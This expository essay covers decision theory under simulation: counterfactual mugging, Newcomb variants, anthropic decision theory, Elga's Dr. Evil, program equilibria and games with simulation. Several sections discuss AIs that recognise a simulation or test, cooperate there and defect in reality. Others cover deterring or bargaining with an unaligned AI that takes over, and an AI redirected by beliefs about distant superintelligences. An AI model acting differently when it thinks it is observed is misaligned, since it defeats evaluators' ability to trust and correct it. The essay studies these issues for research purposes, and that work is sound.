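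Cooper and colleagues point out that in this causal calculation, the agent influences either the forecast or the real choice, but never both. Under a theory like FDT, it influences both. A UDT agent reaches the same answer without estimating s.

### Forged signs

An agent that behaves differently when it believes it is simulated gives other people a reason to make it believe so. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the clock is always stopped in the predictor's simulation and always running in reality. The agent pays if the clock is stopped and refuses if it is running. As in the version with a digit of pi, only the simulated copy pays, so this policy is worth $5,000, $50 more than always paying.

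Now suppose that a dishonest assistant, who gets to keep whatever the agent hands over, sometimes stops the clock in the real room. Let f be the probability, judged before the coin toss, that the agent will meet this forged sign in reality. It then pays $100 that it meant to keep, so its policy is worth

$5,000 − $100 × f

The real agent faces a request only on tails, so f is at most 0.5. If the assistant stops the clock at every real request, the policy is worth $4,950, the same as always paying. (This is an original example, not one from the decision theory literature.)

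At these stakes, the forger only takes back what the agent gained by cheating, but larger requests are more dangerous. Suppose the predictor asks for $50,000 on tails and still offers $10,000 on heads. An agent that can't detect simulations should refuse, since always paying has an expected value of −$20,000. But an agent that trusts its sign completely thinks that only copies will pay, so it ignores the size of the request. Its policy is actually worth $5,000 − $50,000 × f, which is negative once f is above 0.1.

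An updateless agent can protect itself by including the chance of forgery in its prior. It should pay on seeing a stopped clock only if f times the price is less than $5,000. If it feels certain after seeing the clock that it is the copy, that should not change the calculation, because the victim of a forgery feels equally certain.

A con artist might have no real coin or predictor. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader posed as Omega, said the coin had landed tails, and asked every other reader for $100. Someone answered, "I don't believe you." When another reader replaced the $100 with the murder of 15 people, a commenter replied that a person who seemed to face this choice was more likely to have gone insane. A stopped clock that appears just as someone is asking for a fortune deserves the same suspicion.

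A forged sign that indicates only a simulation without effects won't change the choices of an agent that understands the cancellation argument. The agent may well believe the sign, but it still chooses as if it were outside a simulation. The agent most at risk is one that sees a stopped clock and concludes that its choices have no consequences. It might give its life savings to a stranger out of curiosity.

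### Real money and simulated experiences

So far the agent has wanted something in the real world, such as money in the real agent's pocket. Another agent might instead want pleasant experiences in its own future, whether simulated or not. The two agents behave alike in ordinary life, but they can act differently once either thinks it may be a copy.

Suppose that the predictor keeps the simulation running long enough for the copy to spend whatever it finds in the simulated boxes. A copy that wants real money for the real agent will take one box, but a copy that cares only about its own future experiences will take both, since it can spend the extra simulated $1,000 and gains nothing from a filled box in the real world. A self-interested agent that follows CDT doesn't even need to know whether it is the copy, because taking both boxes brings it $1,000 more either way. The predictor sees the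 copy take both boxes, and the real agent gets only $1,000.

If the predictor switches the simulation off as soon as it has its answer, a copy that suspects this and values its own future may put off answering for as long as it can. A real agent with the same suspicion would also stall in front of the boxes.

Two copies of an agent can therefore share the aim "I want the best for myself", word for word, and still want different things. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares them to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

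### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong argues that what copies want for one another can matter more than the probabilities they assign to being one copy or another. He shows this with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about self-locating belief. Researchers toss a fair coin and create one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person must decide how much to pay for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails.

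The people are identical, so they all buy or they all refuse. If they care about everyone's total winnings, buying at price x loses x on heads and gains 2 × (1 − x) on tails. The expected gain is 1 − 3x/2, so they should pay up to £2/3. If they care about average winnings, buying gains only 1 − x on tails, so they should pay at most £1/2. Neither calculation uses the probability that the coin landed tails given that they exist, which thirders and halfers disagree about.

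Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfish people. In an example with two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, only one of them exists if the coin lands heads, and each is equally likely to be the one. A *physically selfish* Snow White cares only about her own body, so she doesn't care what happens in a world that contains only Sleeping Beauty. A *psychologically selfish* Snow White counts whoever exists alone as herself, because that person has the same mind, but she doesn't care about a second copy who exists alongside her.

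| What each person wants | Value on heads | Value on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total winnings | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| The highest average winnings | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Her own winnings (physical) | −x or 0, equally likely | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Her own winnings (psychological) | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

Both kinds of selfish person would say "everything for me", yet they should pay different prices. Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable idea, and expects that selfish agents who can change their definition of selfishness will be motivated to do so.

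The same distinction makes a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom somewhat less strange. A philosopher lives in one of two possible universes, the larger of which contains a trillion trillion times as many philosophers like him. If he reasons as a thirder, he may bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, whatever the physicists find. Armstrong replies that a selfish philosopher should bet only at even odds, because he collects one prize if he is right. A philosopher who wants the highest total winnings should bet at a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe all his counterparts win the same bet, which multiplies the total.

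*Anthropic decision theory* extends this method to agents that aren't exact copies. Armstrong uses the term *linking* for a restriction on the choices two agents can jointly make, such as "we will both do the same". A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by believing it. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who both believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, and so they do choose alike. If they both believe they will choose differently, each defects, and the belief turns out false. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using only the probabilities an outsider would give to the possible worlds. Armstrong regards the theory as a version of UDT for problems about self-location, and defends it on the ground that agents who follow it gain by doing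 so.

Armstrong's method can be applied to Newcomb's problem, though he doesn't discuss it here. Suppose a selfish agent doesn't know whether it is real or a copy, and a copy gets nothing whatever it does. If the agent and its counterpart accept that they will choose alike, one-boxing gives the agent an even chance of getting $1,000,000, while two-boxing gives it an even chance of getting $1,000. So even a selfish agent should take one box, although a selfish causal decision theorist would take both.

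This arrangement can fail if a stopped clock reveals to a selfish copy that it is in a simulation. The copy then knows that it will never see the million, so it takes both boxes if it gets even a little pleasure from a simulated $1,000. The real agent then receives at most $1,000 and might wish it had bound itself in advance. But Armstrong's principle that agents can commit their future selves has an exception for selfish copies, since they don't share the same preferences.

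### The "sim or not sim" game

The cancellation argument assumed that the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely it is to be simulated. The forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a game where it does. A player sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her, each facing what looks like the same computer. The simulated computers don't create further copies. Every player cares only about her own payoff:

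| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| Original player | 1 | 0.9 |
| Simulated copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The player gets 0.1 more by pressing "sim", whoever she is, so a causal decision theorist presses it. Several commenters saw nothing more to discuss.

Others noticed that a player who presses "not sim" can be sure of getting 0.9. All the players reason alike, so if she presses "not sim", the original pressed it too and the copies never came into existence. If she presses "sim", then so did the original, and she is only one of 1,001 players. The average payoff is then

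(1 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 1,001 ≈ 0.201

So a player who treats her choice as evidence about who she is should press "not sim". The post's author later restated the game in dollars. The original gets $10 for pressing "sim" and $9 for "not sim", while each copy gets $2 or $1. The average for "sim" is about $2.01, compared with $9 for "not sim". The author also asked what would happen if the computer waited a year before running the simulation. By the same evidential reasoning, the player would then learn what year it is by pressing "not sim".

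One commenter thought this reasoning confuses bad news with bad results, and compared it to destroying the evidence for global warming, which would make everyone expect a better future without improving it. Similarly, an original who presses "sim" loses her assurance that she is the original, but she still gets 1 instead of 0.9.

The comparison holds for the original, who does lose 0.1 by pressing "not sim". However, pressing "sim" also adds a thousand players with low payoffs to the world, which destroying evidence doesn't do. Another commenter asked whether people would still press "sim" if the copies were horribly punished. Suppose each copy gets −10 for pressing "sim" and −10.1 for pressing "not sim". Each player still gets 0.1 more by pressing "sim", but if they all press "not sim", nobody is punished. It is hard to feel comfortable pressing "sim" in that version unless you already know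 you are the original.

Which button is better in the first version depends on what the player wants. Armstrong's categories, applied to this game, give the following values:

| What the player wants | "Sim" | "Not sim" | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's payoff | 1 | 0.9 | Sim |
| The total of all payoffs | 201 | 0.9 | Sim |
| The average payoff | 0.201 | 0.9 | Not sim |
| Her own payoff (physical) | 0.201 | 0.0009 | Sim |
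| Her own payoff (psychological) | 0.201 | 0.9 | Not sim |

In the two selfish rows, the player is assumed to be equally likely to be any of the 1,001 possible people. If she is physically selfish, "not sim" usually means that she never exists, which she values at zero. Her chance of being the lone original is 1 in 1,001, so "not sim" is worth 0.9/1,001. If she is psychologically selfish, she counts the lone original as herself, so "not sim" is worth the full 0.9. The post stipulates only that the players are egoists, so they could be selfish in either sense.

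A commenter suggested reversing the copies' payoffs, so that they do better by pressing "not sim". The causal decision theorist then has trouble too. If she expects to press "sim", she is almost certainly a copy and should press "not sim". If she expects to press "not sim", she must be the original and should press "sim". As with the full box in the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent that starts by estimating who it is can keep reversing its decision. Comparing policies instead avoids this problem.

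### Steering an agent with promises and threats

Someone who can run simulations can influence what an agent does in reality if the agent cares about what happens to it inside a simulation. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a case that needs only one copy. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, writes to tell him that it has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't.

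Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he should consider himself just as likely to be the duplicate as to be Dr. Evil. Elga argues for this with the example of Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and the toss doesn't affect the duplication. When Al wakes up, he should assign heads a probability of 10%, even if he learns that he is Al. If he instead learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, Elga says he should still assign heads a probability of 10%. It follows that Al should consider himself equally likely to be either person.

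The argument depends on that last 10%. If Al's credence in being Al is a, then after learning this his credence in heads is 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)), which equals 10% only when a is one half. An Al who is 90% sure that he is Al would give heads a probability of 50%. Elga tries to rebut this by imagining that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Someone would wake up with Al's memories either way, so waking up with them is no evidence about the coin.

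Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, isn't persuaded by Elga's argument. He points out that on some theories of knowledge, a person's evidence depends on their connection to the world as well as on how things seem to them, so the real Dr. Evil could have evidence that the duplicate lacks. He doesn't expect this to trouble Elga, who rejects such theories. Weatherson puts more weight on a case with infinitely many duplicates, numbered from zero. If every number is equally probable, each has probability zero, even though the person is certain to have one of them. Weatherson also thinks Elga confuses risk with uncertainty, because having no idea which of two people you are may not be the same as knowing the odds are even.

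Even if Elga is right about the probabilities, Dr. Evil surrenders only because he is afraid of being tortured himself. Suppose instead that he only wants the Earth to be destroyed. The duplicate's controls aren't connected to anything, so the duplicate's choice has no effect on the Earth, and Dr. Evil doesn't care about the duplicate's pain. The cancellation argument then applies, and he should fire however likely he is to be the duplicate.

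Elga admits some discomfort with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of duplicate brains and arranging for them to be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could then have made thousands that would be tortured if they didn't surrender, Dr. Evil could have made millions, and the fate of the Earth would depend on who made more. Rolf Nelson proposed on his blog using simulations in a similar way to deter an AI. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he guessed that Elga, if asked, would honestly say that he wouldn't surrender in Dr. Evil's position.

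An offer can work as well as a threat. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes one to AIs that might take over the world. If humans ever build a superintelligent AI that shares their values and settle much of the universe, they should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over in one of these simulations and leaves the humans on Earth alive and free, the simulators give it ten real planets. To earn them, the AI must change its own code so that it will never harm those humans, and it must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is being simulated. An AI that fails can expect at best a server to run on.

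A real AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would then have a reason to spare the Earth, because it might be in one of the simulations. By sparing the Earth, it gives up one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If s is its credence that it is in a simulation of this kind, it should spare the Earth when 10 × s is more than 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11.

If the AI wants paperclips anywhere, running more copies doesn't by itself make this a better bargain for it. Suppose the simulators divide the ten planets among N copies. The chance of being real falls to 1/(N + 1) and the chance of being a copy rises to N/(N + 1), but each copy earns only 10/N planets. The expected gain is 10/(N + 1) and the expected loss is 1/(N + 1), so the ratio is ten to one for any N. The bargain would improve if the simulators offered more planets in total.

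An AI that wants only its own survival is different, because each copy cares about its own survival and not that of the other copies. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask such an AI for much more. They would let it live if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared the Earth, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither.

Soares had argued against several earlier versions of the idea, and Matolcsi answers his objections. One is that the humans who make the offer may be too rare. If success required 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, all the matter the successful humans had wouldn't be enough to trade for even one star for the worlds that failed. Matolcsi doubts that success was ever so unlikely, particularly when judged from 200 years ago. Soares also suspects that the successful humans would rather use their planets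 for something else. Matolcsi replies that only a few people need to contribute, and promises to be one of them.

Dr. Evil's message was a threat. An updateless agent can discourage threats with a policy of refusing them, as in Soares and Fallenstein's computer virus case, but refusing offers brings no such benefit. Matolcsi rules out torture, chiefly because it would be wrong, and agrees that a clever AI might not give in to it anyway.

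An agent can also be misled by simulations that nobody ever runs. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* discusses an AI whose goals refer to whatever is causing its observations. For example, it might be built to do what its programmers want, and to identify the programmers as the source of the text it receives. If the AI comes to believe that most agents with its observations are in simulations run by some distant superintelligence, it will conclude that the superintelligence is the source of the text. It may then start doing what the superintelligence wants, even though nobody has tampered with it. The AI's own model of the superintelligence is enough to cause this, and the superintelligence would prefer that the AI expect the simulations without its ever having to run them. For this to happen, the AI must reason about the causes of what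 it observes, must expect distant superintelligences to want influence over its future, and must have goals that a belief about its surroundings can redirect.

### Whether near-certainty is a mistake

In comments under Arbital's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI that reached such a belief would be making an error. *We can imagine two regimes* (Christiano, 2015) distinguishes a mild form of the problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few bad predictions because it thinks it may be simulated, and people correct them. The damage is limited as long as no small set of errors can be disastrous, which he considers a hard requirement in itself. In the severe form, the AI is 99.999% sure that it is simulated and could make tens of thousands of bad predictions before changing its mind.

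Christiano calls the severe form a failure of learning. An AI that has predicted a hundred times that a simulator would step in, and been wrong each time, should have noticed the pattern. Yudkowsky replied that the belief might be correct. Simulating an early AI would take very little of a superintelligence's computing power. If the superintelligence can steer the AI only when the AI correctly predicts that millions of copies of it exist, the superintelligence has a reason to create them. The belief would then be true, so a safeguard that removes false beliefs would not remove it.

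Christiano answered that the mistake is to assume that one is equally likely to be any observer with the same experiences, and that calling the resulting belief "true" or "false" assumes too much philosophy. He mentioned AIXI, a theoretical ideal learner that has to compete with every possible predictor, including simple ones that reject the argument for being simulated. He thought AIXI might assign a probability of 50% or even 99.999% to being simulated, but not one with dozens of nines.

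How much an AI can learn from its failed predictions depends on what the simulators do. Suppose the AI starts out 99.999% confident that it is simulated, and that half of the remaining simulators would reveal themselves at each prediction. If nothing odd happens, the probability that it is simulated falls below one half after 17 predictions and is negligible after a hundred. But a simulator that wants to influence one important decision has no reason to reveal itself earlier. Until that decision, the simulated copies and the real AI see the same things, and neither has any failed predictions to learn from. Christiano's argument is therefore strong against a belief that is tested repeatedly, but weak against one whose only prediction is about the decision that matters.

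Elga's principle doesn't settle the dispute in Yudkowsky's favour either, because it covers only copies that exist in the same world as the agent. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to every merely possible copy, since people would then have to take seriously each brain in a vat that might have had their experiences. An AI usually doesn't know that its copies exist. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to a superintelligence running a million of them. If it divides that 1% among the original and the copies, its credence in being simulated can't rise above 1%. If it instead weights each world by the number of agents in it, original or simulated, as a thirder does, it expects 10,000 copies for one original and is 99.99% sure that it is simulated. Two AIs could have the same evidence about superintelligences but use these different methods, and a promised reward that would sway the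 second might be far too small to sway the first.

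## How a predictor can keep its predictions reliable

A predictor gets a forecast wrong when its copy of the agent chooses differently from the real agent. The most direct way to prevent this is to give both the same information.

### Giving the copy the same inputs

As in the program with two calls, a deterministic agent and its copy make the same choice if their inputs match. The input is everything that could affect the choice, including the agent's observations, its memories and any random numbers it uses. If one suspects that it is the copy, so does the other. An agent can recognise the simulation only if the copy's input differs from the original's.

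If a predictor gives the simulated agent the same inputs as the real one, its forecast will be right, but the agent can still take both boxes because it believes that nothing in a simulation matters.

The predictor has to know in advance everything the real agent will observe. If it runs the copy on Monday and the real agent chooses on Tuesday, the copy has to see Tuesday's date. Kovarik and colleagues note that simple programs already undergo tests they can't distinguish from real use. Richer surroundings are harder to copy. If the programs in their charity example had to send money from the donors' online bank accounts, instead of just returning an amount, the trusted third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. It may be easier to let the real agent see less than to show the copy more. For example, a predictor that can't reproduce a running clock can remove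 the clock from the surroundings of both.

Randomness causes a separate problem if the agent tosses a real coin, because the predictor can't copy a toss that hasn't happened yet. A program that generates random numbers from a seed in its memory doesn't cause this problem, because copying the memory copies the seed. With a real coin, the agent and its simulation can act differently, even though neither can learn from the toss which one it is. If each independently takes one box with probability p, their choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5.

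An agent can use this to cheat without recognising anything. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a game in which the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. Money sent doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose the first player runs a copy of the second and sends the money only if the copy returns the $4. If the second player is greedy with probability d, independently each time, it expects

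(1 − d) × (2 + 4d)

Always returning the $4 brings the second player $2, but being greedy a quarter of the time brings $2.25, because the copy has usually been fair when the real player is greedy. Cooper and colleagues solve this by running the copy twice with independent random numbers and sending the money only if it is fair both times. A second player who is greedy with probability d then expects (1 − d)² × (2 + 4d) dollars, which is highest at d = 0.

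### Checking the whole policy

If the predictor can't remove a distinguishing sign, it can still make cheating unprofitable. Suppose it examines the agent's whole policy, and fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box both when the clock has stopped and when it is running:

| Choice when the clock has stopped | Choice when the clock is running | Real agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
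| One box | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

When the predictor watched only the simulated copy, an agent could earn $1,001,000 by taking one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality. That policy now earns $1,000, so an updateless agent takes one box whether it is in the simulation or in reality.

This rule makes the predictor wrong about an agent that takes both boxes only when the clock has stopped. In reality, that agent will take one box and find it empty. A predictor that considered only what the agent does when the clock is running would be right about all four policies. The stricter rule makes sense when the predictor doesn't know what the real agent will observe, or which details the agent uses as a sign that it is being simulated.

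Learning a whole policy can take a lot of work. For one clock, the predictor can run the copy twice. If twenty details could each take two values, it would need 1,048,576 runs. Reading the program may be quicker, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether the output depends on a particular part of the input. One design by Cooper and colleagues has to discourage programs from using private random numbers. They can't always tell whether a program's action depends on those numbers, so they check whether the program reads them at all. A predictor could likewise leave the box empty for any agent that looks at the clock, though this would also penalise agents that look at it and ignore it.

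### Predicting by proof

If a predictor proves a theorem about the agent instead of simulating it, there is no copy of the agent that could notice that it is being simulated. The most developed work on this approach is about *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program and the programs read each other's code before they choose.

In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld told Filan (2026) that researchers first proposed these games in the 1980s and then reinvented them several times, and that the early papers all found the same program for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0), two players who both submit this program get 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a *program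 equilibrium*. But the equilibrium is fragile, because an extra space in one player's code makes both programs defect.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced comparing code with searching for a proof. Their program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

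It's less obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and that depends on what the other can prove. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, breaks the circle. It concerns any formal system that contains Peano arithmetic. If the system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. The argument for two FairBots goes like this:

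1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. So if P is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, and Peano arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove P.

Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs don't have to be identical. They can be written in different programming languages and, to some extent, even use different axioms.

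Filan compares the result to a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove. A different program might defect if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperate. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions swapped.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

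A search through all possible proofs never ends if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. Two programs that search only for proofs up to some maximum length can still cooperate if both limits are high enough.

If a predictor uses proofs instead of simulations, its theorem still has to cover what the real agent will see. Suppose an agent takes one box if the clock has stopped and both if it is running. If the real agent will see a running clock, a proof that it takes one box when the clock has stopped leads to the same false forecast as a simulation with a stopped clock.

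If the opponent is a large neural network, it may also be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent, but Filan isn't sure that anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

### Simulating an opponent that simulates back

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. This works if only one player does it. If both do, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever answers. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking:

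```
def grounded_bot(opponent):
    # with small probability epsilon, cooperate at once
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    # otherwise simulate the opponent against this program and copy it
    return opponent(grounded_bot)
```

When two such programs play each other, every run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The chance of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. At ε = 0.01, they run 99 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on up the chain, so both real players cooperate. Oesterheld likens this to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move.

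Now suppose that the opponent always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection, so the defector expects

5 × ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating as long as ε is below one half.

Defecting occasionally is more tempting. An opponent that cooperates with probability c, choosing afresh each time it runs, expects

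1 − c + (4 − c) × (ε + (1 − ε) × c)

In this dilemma, always cooperating is the best reply only if ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 0.4, a player that always cooperates gets 3 and one that always defects gets 2.6, but one that defects one time in six gets about 3.02. So ε must be smaller than it would need to be if constant defection were the only alternative. In practice, a designer would choose an ε far below either limit.

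All of this assumes that the opponent can't tell whether it is the real player. In the program game it can't, because its input is the code of the program it is playing against either way. But if it could also check how many programs were already running on the computer, it could cooperate when simulated and defect when real, and Oesterheld's program would do no better than the simple copying opponent.

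Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that the simulating program also cooperates with the proof-based one, so two players can cooperate without first agreeing on a method.

### More players and private coin tosses

Oesterheld's program may run forever when there are three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more. At ε = 0.01, the process has only about a 1% chance of finishing.

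Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program first draw a random "time step". A program on the first step acts at once. A program on a later step simulates all the players on every earlier step, then acts based on the resulting history. It sets each simulation's step by choosing the random numbers it passes in. Each layer of simulation is on an earlier step than the one above it, so the process ends. A simulated program doesn't know how many steps come after its own and can't tell that it is being simulated, just as players in a game of unknown length can't tell whether they have reached the last round.

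If these programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by coordinating, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without a shared source, they can sustain fewer outcomes, because each program draws its own time step and may miss a defection that the others detect.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a split of 9 each, but a single pirate who hires one against a defector achieves nothing. Suppose the first pirate defects three times out of four. Each of the others independently detects this in its own simulations with probability at most 3/4, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time.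 The first pirate averages at least 10.75 pieces. If the others punish it by defecting too, it still averages about 10.66, which is more than its fair share.

With shared random numbers, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that learn about each other only by simulation can't sustain full cooperation here, under the mild condition that the programs don't punish a defector by refusing to halt. Running more simulations, as in the $3 game, isn't enough, because the pirates need to act on the same evidence at the same time.

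### Paying to simulate

A predictor might not bother to simulate if it had to pay. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the AI to pretend to malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer simulate the AI first, and she then trusts it only if the simulated AI cooperates. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

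| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium and Alice walks away. The last row adds a second kind of equilibrium, in which Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. At those odds, Alice expects $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts, and Bobble expects $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects. Both do better than if Alice had walked away. Some defection remains because if Bobble never defected, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bobble could then rob her.

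Making simulation cheaper leads Bobble to defect less often, only 1% of the time if a simulation costs $1,000. Alice still has to simulate five times out of six to keep Bobble indifferent. The old equilibrium, in which Alice expects a defection and walks away without paying to check, also remains.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell whether Alice has simulated it or can't act on what it knows. If it could recognise the simulation, it could cooperate there and defect afterwards, and Alice would lose $107,000, including the simulation fee. They also warn that Bobble might give Alice fake code, or change the code after she has tested it, in which case her forecast would be accurate but about the wrong program.

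Even the ability to simulate someone perfectly can leave both people worse off. Suppose two people can found a startup that earns each of them 100. The second will put her share in an account behind a four-letter password. If the first can't simulate her, he won't risk jail on a guess that has one chance in 456,976 of being right, so both are willing to go ahead. If he can easily simulate her, he will learn the password and steal her money. She foresees this and turns the project down, so neither earns the 100.

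Simulation can also harm only the player who uses it. In another of their examples, the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that knows it will be predicted can use the prediction to commit itself and leave the predictor worse off. In this game, the second player does better with Left whatever the first does, so the first chooses Down and gets 2. But if the first player is sure to simulate, the second can choose Right, knowing that the first will see this and respond with Up. The second player then gets 2 instead of 1, and the first gets 1 instead of 2.

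In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. In some other games, both players do best if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. So it's worth checking what kind of game the players are in before giving any of them the power to simulate.

### Simulations within simulations

Showing two players a single simulation of their game doesn't help them cooperate, because seeing it tells them that they are real. Kovarik and colleagues remove this evidence by letting the simulated players watch a simulation too, whose players may watch another, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run the next simulation, so the chain eventually stops. The players at the bottom choose without seeing a simulation. Everyone above them sees the results of all the simulations below before choosing.

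Let s be the probability that the device agrees to run a simulation. It is also the probability that a player who is about to choose is simulated, however many simulations that player has seen. Thirders and most halfers agree on this, because in any one run only one pair of players chooses after seeing a given number of simulations.

Suppose that each player cooperates unless it has seen a defection. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who has seen only cooperation gains 2 by defecting if it is real. If it is simulated, its defection sets off defections all the way up to the real game, where it costs the real player 2. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

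2 × (1 − s) ≤ 2 × s

which means that s must be at least one half. If the device refuses 1% of the time, s is 0.99, and defecting has an expected loss of 1.96.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with each round counting s times as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. All known results about such repeated games therefore carry over. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and there are also unfair equilibria, such as one in which a player must accept betrayal whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten. Since each player would have to agree to use the device, Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use it only when they all stand to gain.

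The proof requires that simulated players can't tell they are simulated, and that they care only about the real game. A fixed limit on the number of simulations breaks the first condition. If everyone knows the device never runs more than three, players who have seen three know they are real, and they defect. Players who have seen two can't influence those players, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies down to players who have seen none. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a device with a lever that a person has to pull for each simulation. If that person will certainly go home after the third pull, the players never cooperate, but they still can cooperate if nobody knows when the person will lose patience.

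## How an agent can be designed against these failures

Predictors can protect themselves by copying an agent's inputs more faithfully or by reading its whole policy. Not all will, so an agent's designer has to decide how the agent should treat a sign that it may be a copy.

### A response to every sign

UDT1.1 treats the stopped clock and the running clock as separate inputs and chooses its responses to both together. This prevents one of the two failures, in which the copy takes both boxes because simulated money is worthless. As long as the agent's utility function counts the real agent's money, no pair of responses in which the copy takes both boxes can be the best one.

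The other failure remains. If the agent can reliably tell whether it is being simulated, and the predictor looks only at the simulated copy, the agent still defects in reality. This is not a mistake by the agent's own standard, but the designer may have wanted an agent that others could trust.

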